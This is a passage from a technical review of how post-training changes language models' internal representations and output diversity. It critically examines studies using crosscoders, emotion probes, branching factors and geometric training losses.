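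The source of tuned models' greater confidence, or lower next-token entropy, is still unclear. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, act much like a temperature setting. Du, Li and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons before and after tuning, with similar weights, so new entropy neurons probably don't explain the lower entropy. However, they identified the neurons from the weights alone, so tuning could still have changed how strongly the neurons activate.

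### Many features only look new

Searching for a truth or refusal direction can only reveal changes in concepts the researcher thought to test. A crosscoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from the hidden states of two models at once. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ for a given text but a separate direction in each model. If its direction shrinks to zero in the base model but not in the chat model, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Earlier work suggested that tuning had introduced such features.

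Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which had supervised tuning and RLHF, and found that most of the 3,176 features that seemed new in the chat model were artefacts. Standard crosscoder training penalises the length of every direction, so dropping a weak base direction can give a lower loss than keeping it. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model. To detect both problems, they tested how well each candidate direction, scaled by the best factor, explained the base model's states. Most explained them too well to count as new.

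A training method that limits the number of active features, without penalising length, found more features that passed the test. They included several refusal triggers and features for false statements by the user, requests for a particular response length, and questions about the model itself. One feature had a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?".

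These features affect the output. Minder and colleagues added the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features to the base model's states at the middle layer, then ran the remaining layers of the chat model. This removed 50% of the difference in next-token probabilities near the start of the reply, while adding the less specific half removed 6%. Over whole replies, however, the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder did not capture accounted for at least as much of the difference as its features did.

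The method cannot tell whether a feature that passes the test is a concept that tuning created or an old one that now responds to different text. For example, the base model might already have a feature for personal questions put to a character in a dialogue, and tuning might have made it activate during the model's own turn. In the notation above, tuning would then have changed $f_j(t)$ without adding a new $d_j$.

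### Do emotions become better organised?

Two studies from 2026 compare how base and instruct models represent emotions. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two beside a photograph and an urn. Keeman tested the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The instruct versions had both supervised and preference tuning.

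Probes could detect emotion almost perfectly before tuning. In all six models, a probe for telling emotional scenes from neutral ones had an AUROC of at least 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random emotional scene above a random neutral one.) For telling eight emotions apart, the score went from 0.988 in the base Llama 8B to 0.981 in the instruct version. Tuning therefore did not create or improve the ability to recognise emotions.

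The arrangement of the states did seem to change. Keeman pooled the scenes with 80 texts that name their emotion outright and measured grouping with the silhouette score. For one state, let $a$ be its average distance from the other states in its group, and $b$ its average distance from those in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} ,$$

and the score for a grouping is the average over all states. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups, about 0 for overlapping ones, and negative if states tend to be closer to another group than to their own. One can group the same states by emotion or by type of text:

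| Model | By emotion: base | By emotion: instruct | By text type: base | By text type: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.108 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.117 | 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.133 |

In Llama 8B, the emotion score roughly doubled, and states came to group more strongly by emotion than by text type. Keeman infers that tuning organises what the model already detects. In Gemma, however, the reverse happened, by about the same amount. All the emotion scores are also low. A score of 0.091 means a typical state is only about 9% closer to states with the same emotion than to those with the nearest other emotion.

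The choice of layer might explain the whole pattern. Keeman measured each model at the layer where its emotion probe did best. For the texts that name their emotion, this was layer 18 in the base Llama 8B and layer 32, the last, in the instruct version. In Gemma, it was layer 33 in the base model and layer 22 in the instruct version. If the silhouettes come from these layers, the version with the higher emotion score was measured closer to the output in both families. Keeman prompted the models to name the emotion and used the state just before the answer, so late layers should group by emotion simply because they encode the word the model is about to write. In Llama 1B, where the layers were 12 and 11, the emotion scores hardly differed.

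The statistical evidence is also weak. Keeman calls the geometric results exploratory. In 48 tests of whether scenes with the same emotion cluster across topics, none was significant after correction for multiple testing.

Jeong's follow-up paper gives better support for reuse. The pattern of similarities among emotions barely changed between the base and instruct versions in five model families. The pattern was also similar across those families, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between their instruct models. Different developers post-trained their models differently, so the shared pattern more likely comes from learning to predict human text.

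Gemma 3 1B was the exception and changed on all four of Jeong's measures:

| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between states for unrelated neutral sentences | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Spread of the distances between emotions | 0.333 | 0.165 |
| Layer that separates the emotions best | 9 | 15 |
| Effect of adding an emotion vector | Empty or repetitive text | Coherent emotional text at low strengths |

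Jeong suggests that RLHF restructures only representations that pretraining has left immature. The evidence comes from one model, and two of the four changes are doubtful. The base model's calculations failed numerically from about layer 12 onwards, so the search could not have chosen layer 15, whatever the representations were like. Jeong also takes a larger spread to mean better differentiation between emotions, but by that standard tuning made the representation less mature.

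A tuned model may also use the same emotion representations for itself as for fictional characters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and derived a vector for each emotion from the model's hidden states. These vectors also affected the model when it was acting as the Assistant. For example, adding the "blissful" vector while it read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity over others. The researchers argue that a model learns emotion concepts to predict what people will write, then uses them to play the Assistant. The experiment supports the idea that characters and the Assistant share representations, but it cannot show that the vectors existed before tuning, because both the stories and the vectors come from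 the tuned model.

### How much does reinforcement learning on mathematics add?

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for new features in models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward depended on a correct numerical answer in the required format. In the main experiment, the model they call the base was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already undergone supervised and preference tuning.

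Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into a dictionary of features much as a crosscoder does. They trained one autoencoder on the pooled states of the starting model and all later checkpoints, then kept it fixed, so each feature has the same direction throughout and only its strength can change. Strengths changed most in the late layers, and the features that grew stronger mainly responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around mathematical expressions.

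The researchers then added the strengthened features to the starting model at layer 27 of 28. They report that this recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The detailed results show where most of that gain comes from:

| | Starting model | With features added | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
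| Any answer in the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

On these figures, steering recovered slightly more than the whole gain, so the 80% must come from some other comparison. Either way, most of the gain came from formatting, since the share of correct answers in any format rose by only 3 percentage points after RLVR, well within the margin of error. The model had learned to format answers it could often already find, and steering had the same effect.

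Taken at face value, the 80% figure means that steering does not supply a fifth of the gain. The rest could include new features, but it could also come from better timing in the use of old ones. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When the researchers removed a set of arithmetic-related features from a trained model, its accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 35.8% to 24.2%. Putting the same features into the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added in that experiment. The trained model kept these features active throughout its answer, while in the starting model they faded. A constant vector cannot reproduce a pattern that has to develop over many tokens. Keeping features active for longer could also alter the token path without adding any new direction.

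Longer training seems to improve the reasoning itself. After 2,000 more steps, the share of correct answers, in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But the base model may already have had these abilities. Du, Tang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on 29 word problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most probable token but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 sampled attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. Worked examples in the prompt also helped, raising a base model's accuracy on word problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through training. On harder competition problems, however, examples produced only about a third of the gain from training.

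The method could also miss new features, especially weak or rare ones, because the autoencoder left about half of the variance in the hidden states unexplained (52% at the start of training and 54% at the end).

### Preference tuning can bring out what pretraining left

Of these experiments, only the OLMo comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning by comparing against a matched SFT checkpoint. In that comparison, DPO kept the refusal direction that SFT had produced. This is consistent with the earlier finding that DPO on a base model moved a behaviour's subspace less than SFT did, although the DPO runs also changed behaviour less.

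*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) addresses this question by comparing six versions of a model that differed in the last part of pretraining. After the same SFT, all six had similar refusal rates, general ability and skill at following instructions. But after the same DPO training, their refusal rates diverged, and the version labeled "safety" refused harmful requests most consistently.

To measure the divergence, they compared the variation between versions with the variation between repeated training runs of the same version. The ratio was 3.3 after SFT and 16.4 after DPO. With six versions and three runs of each, a ratio above about 3.1 is significant at the 5% level, so the versions already differed slightly after SFT. These differences barely showed in the versions' behaviour until DPO greatly magnified them.

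DPO's different effects on the six versions make more sense if it draws on structure that pretraining left and SFT did not fully expose. If DPO built refusal from scratch, the same preference data should have had much the same effect on all six. Because the result concerns only behaviour, the hidden difference could be in the refusal direction itself or in how readily harmful requests activate it. Estimating the direction in all six versions just before DPO, and testing whether it predicts how much each one later refuses, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

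## Do tuned models follow fewer paths when they write?

Tuned models produce more similar samples than their base models do, so their hidden-state paths probably spread less too. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the generated text, though. Some researchers have measured the distance between the hidden states of repeated samples, but apparently nobody has used this to compare a base model with its preference-tuned version.

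Turning angle, directness and curvature describe one path at a time. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each write 50 stories from the same prompt, and every path turns by 110° on average. The turning angle would not distinguish the models, even if the base model wrote 50 different stories and the tuned model wrote the same story 50 times.

Under causal attention, two replies to the same prompt share a path up to the first token at which they differ. For a given model, counting different paths is therefore the same as counting different texts. But the text alone isn't enough to determine how far apart the paths are.

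### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how many ways a reply can continue. Their branching factor is the exponential of the reply's entropy per token,

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\Big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $Y_{1:N}$ is a reply of $N$ tokens and $H$ is the entropy of the whole reply. Apart from the division by $N$, this is the formula for effective rank, with the probabilities of replies in place of shares of variance.

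A model that chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of two steps can write four texts, so its branching factor is $B = \sqrt{4} = 2$. A model that chooses among four equally likely tokens at the first step and has only one option at the second can also write four texts, so $B$ is again 2. Because $B$ is an average over the steps, it does not distinguish paths that share their first token in pairs, as in the first case, from paths that all separate at once.

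A low branching factor still allows many texts. With $B = 1.2$, a 100-token reply has as much uncertainty as a choice among $1.2^{100}$ (about 83 million) equally likely texts.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 replies per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The tuned versions had both supervised and preference tuning. The base models' branching factor was often 2 to 5 times that of the tuned models. The gap was widest at the start of the reply, where the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a tuned one. If every token were chosen from 12 equally likely options, two replies would usually differ at the first token. With two options per token and a branching factor of 1.2, they would share about 11 tokens on average before diverging.

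Only the tuned models received a chat template, so some of the gap may come from the template. The gap also depends on the task and the sampling settings. The comparison used a temperature of 1, but on science and engineering questions at a temperature of 0.6, Yang and colleagues report 1.31 for Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for its Instruct version. Even this small difference compounds as a reply gets longer. Over 200 tokens, the base model would have about 100 times as many effective texts.

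*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 at several sizes and found that the instruct models' stories also varied much less in meaning. With most prompting methods, the larger instruct models' stories varied the least.

### Does tuning choose one of the base model's paths?

Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mainly steers a model towards opening words such as "Sure", after which even the base model would have few likely continuations. In their test, the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each reply, but the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word whenever no next token was clearly the most likely. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. This fits the evidence that tuning largely reuses the base model's representations.

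Tuning can also concentrate a model's choice on an answer the base model did not favour. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked 15 pairs of base and instruct models for a number from 1 to 30, and computed the exact probability of each answer. In one pair, the base model's favourite was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the instruct model chose 15 with a probability of 0.993, which leaves it at most 1.07 effective options. The study concludes that the base model's weights do not predict which number tuning will favour.

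*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. It finds that a "seed" in a base model predicts where tuned models concentrate, even those from another family. Both findings could be right if the seed reflects human habits shared by all the training data, and the tuning data determine which habit dominates. In either case, a tuned model can follow a path that its base model would seldom take.

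### Models also narrow their own text

The branching factor usually falls as a reply gets longer, in both base and tuned models. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random characters, so the cause can't simply be that the model has settled on a topic.

To find out why the branching factor falls as a model writes, Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of the model's context with the same number of random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. A tuned model's branching factor started lower and fell faster at first, but the overall pattern was the same. They attribute the decline to the model conditioning on its own text, and treat tuning as a separate influence that sets the level.

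The jump shows that position in the text doesn't lower the branching factor. But any coherent passage, whether or not the model wrote it, might narrow the options compared with random tokens. A passage of the same length by a person or another model would test this.

Part of the base models' decline could also come from the sampling method. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Cutting off the rare tokens resembles lowering the temperature, and in G. and Lindsey's experiment, lowering the temperature was enough to make a base model's entropy fall over a text.

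In another experiment, Yang and colleagues cut a reasoning model's replies at token 25 or token 200 and had the model write new endings. They report that accuracy dropped, especially after the later cut, and infer that the model had committed to its path. But if the sampling settings are unchanged, writing new endings cannot lower average accuracy, because a beginning sampled from the model plus a new ending from the same model is equivalent to an ordinary sample.

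A similar experiment in Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), suggests an explanation. It scored the majority vote over several endings, and early branching did better than late branching. Endings that share a long beginning also share its mistakes, so a vote corrects fewer of them. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows how similar samples remain after a common start, which is relevant to the spread of paths, but it doesn't show that late changes damage a reply.

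### Shared phrases and shared answers

In an earlier study, *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of the replies coincide. They sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts from base models and from models they call RLHF models, such as Llama 2 Chat, which also had supervised tuning. They sampled less randomly from the base models so that both groups' replies would have a similar variety of short word sequences.

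The tuned models still repeated long phrases far more. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of their replies to a prompt. About a quarter of the replies shared a sequence of 25 words, roughly a sentence.

Li and colleagues then aligned the replies with software that biologists use for genetic sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the replies. For a question about Python and JavaScript, the tuned model's replies passed through several of these spans in the same order, with varied text in between. The base model's replies had no such shared sequence of spans. Agreement was strongest near the beginning and the end.

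If the hidden states follow the text, the tuned model's paths should separate and come back together several times instead of spreading steadily. But when the same phrase follows different text, its hidden states are similar at best, because attention brings in information from the earlier text.

Li and colleagues also examined hidden states directly, but did not measure their spread. They trained linear probes on layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 7B to predict tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. The probes did better on the tuned model writing its own text than on the base model writing its own. The base model's states also predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's states predicted the base model's text. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the tuned model plans ahead, but more predictable text would make the task easier for any probe.

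Replies can also differ in wording and still reach the same conclusion. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers a model might still give as it reasons. After every 16 tokens of a reasoning text, they had the model finish the text 16 times and recorded the final answers. If eight endings gave the answer 12 and eight gave the answer 18, the model had two effective answers at that point. The "trajectory" here tracks answer probabilities and doesn't involve hidden states.

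The experiments covered sixteen models and four sets of mathematics and science questions. Six matched pairs of base and instruct models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, show the effect of post-training as a whole. On average, the instruct models had fewer effective answers and switched their leading answer less often. They also committed earlier, meaning that one answer reached an 80% share and stayed above it from an earlier point in the reasoning.

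The paper plots the sizes of these effects but does not give the values. It measures them in standard deviations across all combinations of model and task. Based on the published variances, one standard deviation is about 0.78 for the number of effective answers and 24% of the reasoning's length for the point of commitment. Reasoning texts from one model on one task vary more, with standard deviations of 1.09 answers and 32% of the length. Much of this variation probably comes from some questions being harder than others.

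The instruct models were also more accurate, and a model that usually gets the right answer will have fewer candidate answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues rightly call these comparisons descriptive. A model with fewer final answers may also still reach them by just as many routes, since many different arguments can lead to the same answer.

### Which training stage removes the variety?

Three studies of OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage, differ on which stage matters most. On story writing, Yang and colleagues found that supervised tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect (25.6%, against 14.9% for supervised tuning). *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the models' stories with reference texts and found that DPO reduced diversity much more than supervised tuning, while RLVR had little effect.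 *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how much easier a reply becomes to predict after seeing other replies to the same prompt. By that measure, diversity fell at every stage, including RLVR.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method. The branching factor counts any uncertainty about the next token, including a choice between two synonyms, while a comparison with reference texts depends on what the stories contain.

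Yang and colleagues also tested a set of models that includes one trained with PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF with a separate reward model. Supervised tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO each lowered it further to 2.17. Over 100 tokens, the drop from 2.35 to 2.17 reduces the effective number of texts by a factor of about 2,900. An iterative form of DPO, which trains on the model's latest replies, narrowed the text less. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fresh replies and class PPO as an offline method. But PPO also trains on fresh replies, and it kept no more variety than ordinary DPO.

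The training data can matter as much as the training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three lines of models built from the Olmo 3 7B base model. The Think line learned to reason from the outputs of two other models, and the Instruct line had data from a wider range of sources. Both went through supervised tuning, DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero line had only reinforcement learning, applied directly to the base model. The researchers sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and used a separate model that turns texts into vectors to measure how much the replies differed in meaning.

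| Share of the base model's diversity left | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

DPO reduced diversity by 23 percentage points in the Instruct line but by only 4 in the Think line, where supervised tuning had left little to remove. Supervised tuning for the Instruct line started from the Think model after its own supervised tuning, not from the base model. Diversity fell to 38% in the first round of supervised tuning and rose to 62% in the second. Supervised tuning on broader data can evidently restore some of the diversity that narrower data removed.

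On creative writing, the tuned model told similar stories in different words. From the base model to the final Think model, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct replies only, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions.

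The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because these models had also changed little in ability. On school-level word problems they scored between 50% and 61%, against 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Two other studies found that diversity falls during this kind of training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the trained model gave fewer distinct answers than the base model, even on questions it had not solved. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) sampled 32 replies to each of 300 prompts and found that the reasoning became more similar. Both used questions from the training set, while Karouzos and colleagues used separate benchmarks, so the narrowing may be strongest on questions the model has trained on. RL-Zero also involves no human preferences,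 so its result is of little use for judging preference tuning.

Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning from the Think models' replies before measuring them, which left out most of each model's path. Those models might reach their similar answers by quite different routes.

### From similar text to similar states

If a tuned model writes less varied text, its hidden states probably spread less too, but not necessarily, because tuning also changes the weights. In Tülu 3.1, the effective rank of last-token states on a fixed set of texts rose during supervised tuning and DPO. So if a tuned model wrote 50 similar stories, its hidden states for them could still be further apart than its base model's hidden states for the same stories.

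Conversely, *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) points out that replies with different wording may have hidden states that cluster around a single wrong answer. *Right Makes Might* (2026) trains for a benign version of this by rewarding a model when the hidden states of its correct solutions are similar at a chosen position.

Experiments on single models do link the separation of paths to differences in the text. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the vectors of a prompt and compared the resulting runs. The distance between the runs' hidden states stayed small as long as their tokens were the same, and jumped once the tokens differed. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) found that the hidden states of different solutions to a problem start close together and gradually diverge, while sentence embeddings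 of the same partial solutions overlap for most of the solution. Measures based on such embeddings, including the one used for the Olmo 3 results, may therefore miss differences between replies that are visible in the hidden states.

Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) come closest to the comparison needed here in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They plotted 400 paths that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced from one prompt and found three clusters. However, the replies came from 40 combinations of sampling settings, with temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, so the settings could have caused some of the spread. They also ran Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version on the prompt "The future of AI is". The Instruct version's states formed the least distinct clusters of the six models tested, but the clustering score measures how states group within a run, not how far apart the replies are.

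A suitable measure already exists in work on detecting errors. EigenScore, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes it, takes the hidden state of the last token from each of $m$ replies to one prompt. If $\Sigma$ is the $m \times m$ matrix of covariances between these states and $\alpha$ is a small constant, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I),$$

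in the version that *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses. It is low when the states lie close together and high when they point in many directions.

This score would need some changes before it could be used to compare a base model with its tuned version. If tuning made every hidden state 10% longer, the score would rise by about 0.19 even if the replies were no more varied. Dividing the average distance between replies to the same prompt by the average distance between replies to different prompts would avoid this. The last token is also a poor choice because a tuned model usually ends with the same marker, while a base model may run until the length limit and stop at an arbitrary word. States at matched positions within the reply would be more comparable.

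*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) already collects most of the data such a test requires. It samples 20 replies per prompt, selects prompts that lead to both correct and false answers, and records the hidden states at every layer and token for some correct and some false replies. Running this procedure on a base model, its SFT version and its preference-tuned version would show whether the spread of hidden states shrinks and at which stage. Adding the crossed design, in which each model also reads the other models' replies, would separate the effect of less varied text from the effect of the new weights.

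## Does changing the geometry change the behaviour?

In experiments, changing a model's hidden states can change its behaviour, and so can training on their geometry. But these experiments mostly change where the states lie, and none shows that preference tuning works by changing the shape of the token path.

A correlation between path shape and behaviour is weak evidence because the generated text can produce both. Suppose a tuned model's paths are straighter than its base model's, and people prefer its replies. Tuning may have taught the model to write short, orderly lists. If readers like lists and lists produce straight paths, straightness and preference will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Teacher forcing removes this problem by holding the text fixed, but the new weights could still change the path and the next-token probabilities separately.

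### Three ways to test for a cause

A better test is to change the geometry and see whether the behaviour changes too. Researchers can alter the hidden states while the model runs, train the model with a loss on its hidden states, or copy hidden states from a tuned model into the original.

Researchers who alter the states have a hard time changing one geometric property at a time. The usual method of steering adds the same vector to every state, which moves the path at that layer but leaves its shape unchanged. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an alternative that rotates each state towards a target without changing the state's length. This moves different states by different amounts, so it changes the shape of the path. If the behaviour also changes, either the new position or the new shape could be responsible.

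*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) warns that strong steering can make a model's output incoherent. A badly distorted trajectory accompanied by incoherent text would reveal little about the model's ordinary behaviour.

These problems limit what we can conclude from two interventions in earlier sections. Erasing the directions that encode difficulty barely changed the path's shape. Bending the path in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* also changed the content of the state.

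*ControlJEPA* (2026) points out that penalties on turning, such as the one in Semantic Tube Prediction, constrain only the direction of movement. A path can satisfy them and still end arbitrarily far from where it should. Training can also change much more than a geometric loss measures, and detecting that requires a transplant.

### A geometric loss that works for another reason

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) combined training with transplants. They started from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and asked it questions such as "What month is four months after June?" It was correct whenever the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but answered only 36.3% of all 1,074 questions correctly.

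Earlier work had found that the model represents numbers partly as points on circles. On a circle with period $T$, the ideal point for the number $v$ is

$$u_v = \big(\cos(2\pi v/T),\ \sin(2\pi v/T)\big).$$

With a period of 10, the numbers 3 and 13 share a point. The model's actual states only roughly follow this pattern. Todd and colleagues trained a small adapter at layer 4 to bring the average layer-18 state for each number closer to its ideal point. They did this for both the starting month and the offset. The loss covered 14 of the state's 4,096 dimensions and did not depend on the model's answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model in the standard way, on the correct answers.

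In a second task, the model had to continue text wrapped to a fixed width and put the line breaks in the right places. Its layer 5 states lie along a helix, ordered by the number of characters since the last line break. The states move along this helix as a line fills up, so here the geometry is part of the token path. However, the loss set a position for each character count and did not directly penalise turning.

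| | Months: correct answers | Line breaks: average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.3% | 13.5 characters |
| Standard fine-tuning | 71.9% | 4.6 characters |
| Training on the geometry alone | 73.3% | 7.3 characters |
| Original model with the sharpened coordinates copied in | 37.3% | 12.9 characters |

On the months task, geometric training did as well as standard fine-tuning with the best settings found for each. The two methods also tied, at 62.8%, when the settings were chosen on a separate range of sums. On the line-break task, geometric training achieved about 70% of the improvement from standard fine-tuning.

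Geometry mattered on the months task. Accuracy fell to 28.4% when the researchers put the circles in random planes, and to 10.2% when they assigned the numbers to the wrong points. Spacing the numbers evenly along a line gave 60.5%, so the circles did more than make the numbers easier to read. The shape mattered much less on the line-break task. Training the model to represent the character count along a single direction gave an error of 7.9 characters, compared with 7.3 for the helix.

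For the transplant in the last row of the table, Todd and colleagues ran the original model but replaced its coordinates in the supervised dimensions with those of a fine-tuned model. This recovered almost none of the gain, whichever fine-tuned model they used. The geometric loss had improved the behaviour, but the sharper geometry it produced was not enough to do so by itself.

Most of the gain on months was in other dimensions. When the researchers copied the 16 directions in which the two models' states differed most, accuracy rose to 65.5% with standard fine-tuning and 68.9% with geometric training. They describe this as 91–94% of the fine-tuned models' performance, which is 82–88% of the gain. These directions mainly carried the sum of the month and the offset. Replacing each copied value with the average for questions with the same sum kept accuracy above 60%, but using the average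 for questions with the same offset reduced it to 38.5% or less.

Training on the two inputs therefore seems to have given the model a clearer representation of their sum, in dimensions the loss did not supervise. Earlier work locates the addition at about layer 18, so the transplant may also have failed because the clearer inputs arrived there too late to be useful. The transplant also combines new inputs with the old sum, a mixture neither model would normally produce.

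The original geometry still matters despite this failure. On lines of 150 characters, removing the three main directions that represent the count raised the original model's error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. So a model can depend on a representation even if sharpening it helps little.

Results from training with a loss on path shape could be misleading in the same way. If people preferred a model's replies after it was trained to follow straighter paths, the cause might be something else the training changed, with the straightness only a by-product. The same doubt applies to the small GPT-2 models that became more confident after training with a penalty on turning.

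### Pulling correct answers together

Hidden-Align, the method in *Right Makes Might*, adds a geometric loss to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes ten replies to a mathematics problem, and the method takes the last-layer state of each correct reply at the token just before the boxed answer. If $P$ is the set of all pairs of correct replies to that problem, the full loss is

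$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAPO}} + 0.001\Big(1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \cos(h_i, h_j)\Big).$$

The baseline, DAPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that favours replies scoring above the average for their problem. The extra term pulls the correct replies' states towards a common direction. These states already have an average cosine similarity of about 0.84 at this token, compared with about 0.4 during the reasoning.

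Training started from Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained. Adding Hidden-Align to DAPO raised the average score over eight mathematics benchmarks from 37.4 to 41.2 for the 1.7B model, from 52.0 to 58.2 for the 4B model and from 60.3 to 65.7 for the 14B model.

These are large gains, but the comparison with other losses casts some doubt on the explanation. The table gives the 4B model's average on four of the benchmarks:

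| Effect of the extra loss on the states | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (DAPO alone) | 41.7 |
| Pulls correct replies together | 49.7 |
| Pushes all replies apart | 45.3 |
| Pushes incorrect replies apart | 44.4 |
| Pulls all replies together | 42.6 |
| Pushes correct replies away from incorrect ones | 41.2 |

The paper concludes that pulling correct replies together is the only change that gives a consistent improvement. But pushing all replies apart, including correct ones, also beat the baseline on all four benchmarks. Either two nearly opposite changes both help, or scores vary by several points between training runs. The paper reports the best checkpoint of each run and gives no results from repeated runs that could distinguish between these explanations.

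The choice of token also complicates the interpretation, because a last-layer state mainly serves to predict the next token, which here is always the start of the marker for the boxed answer. Much of the similarity could come from this shared next token. Some of it does seem to relate to the answer, since two correct replies had more similar states than a correct and an incorrect one.

Hidden-Align changes where the hidden states lie at a single token. It does not constrain the path to that token, and its reward does not involve human preferences.

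### Choosing samples by the direction of reward

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used geometry to choose the training data, with no geometric term in the language model's loss. Its dialogue experiment is more relevant to preference tuning because it is a form of RLHF. The experiment started from models that already had supervised tuning on the task, and its rewards came from a model of human preferences.

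For each prompt, the language model writes several replies. GEOALIGN takes the last-layer state at the end of each one and forms every pair with different rewards. The vector from the lower-reward state to the higher-reward state is

$$\delta = h(y_w) - h(y_l).$$

A small separate network maps these vectors into a space where they point in more similar directions, and a weighted average gives the consensus. A reply's score is its total disagreement with this consensus over all its pairs. GEOALIGN replaces replies that have unusually high scores with other replies to the same prompt.

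The baseline was GRPO, the algorithm DAPO derives from. With GEOALIGN, the average mathematics score rose from 39.81 to 40.44 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 54.78 to 55.94 for Qwen3-4B. Another language model scored the dialogue replies from 0 to 1, and those scores rose from 0.835 to 0.889 for the 1.7B model and from 0.867 to 0.889 for the 4B model.

Zhou and colleagues argue that replies with conflicting directions destabilise training. To test this, they trained the 1.7B model on more such replies. Its mathematics score fell only from 39.81 to 39.71, so these replies seem to do little harm.

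On mathematics, the score may also reflect something other than direction. If 15 of 16 replies are right, the wrong one belongs to 15 pairs and each right one belongs to only one. Because the score is a sum over pairs, it will tend to single out the reply with the unusual reward, whatever its direction. When Zhou and colleagues used an average over pairs instead, the result on mathematics was 39.48, below the baseline.

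On dialogue, the rewards are continuous, so each of the eight replies normally belongs to seven pairs. The sum is then seven times the average, and the two versions should flag much the same replies. Yet the resulting models had final rewards of 0.0848 and 0.0837. That gap is larger than GEOALIGN's lead over GRPO on the same measure (0.0848 against 0.0839), which suggests that chance differences between runs matter. However, the paper reports gains over several random seeds, and the improvement in the judge's scores is larger.

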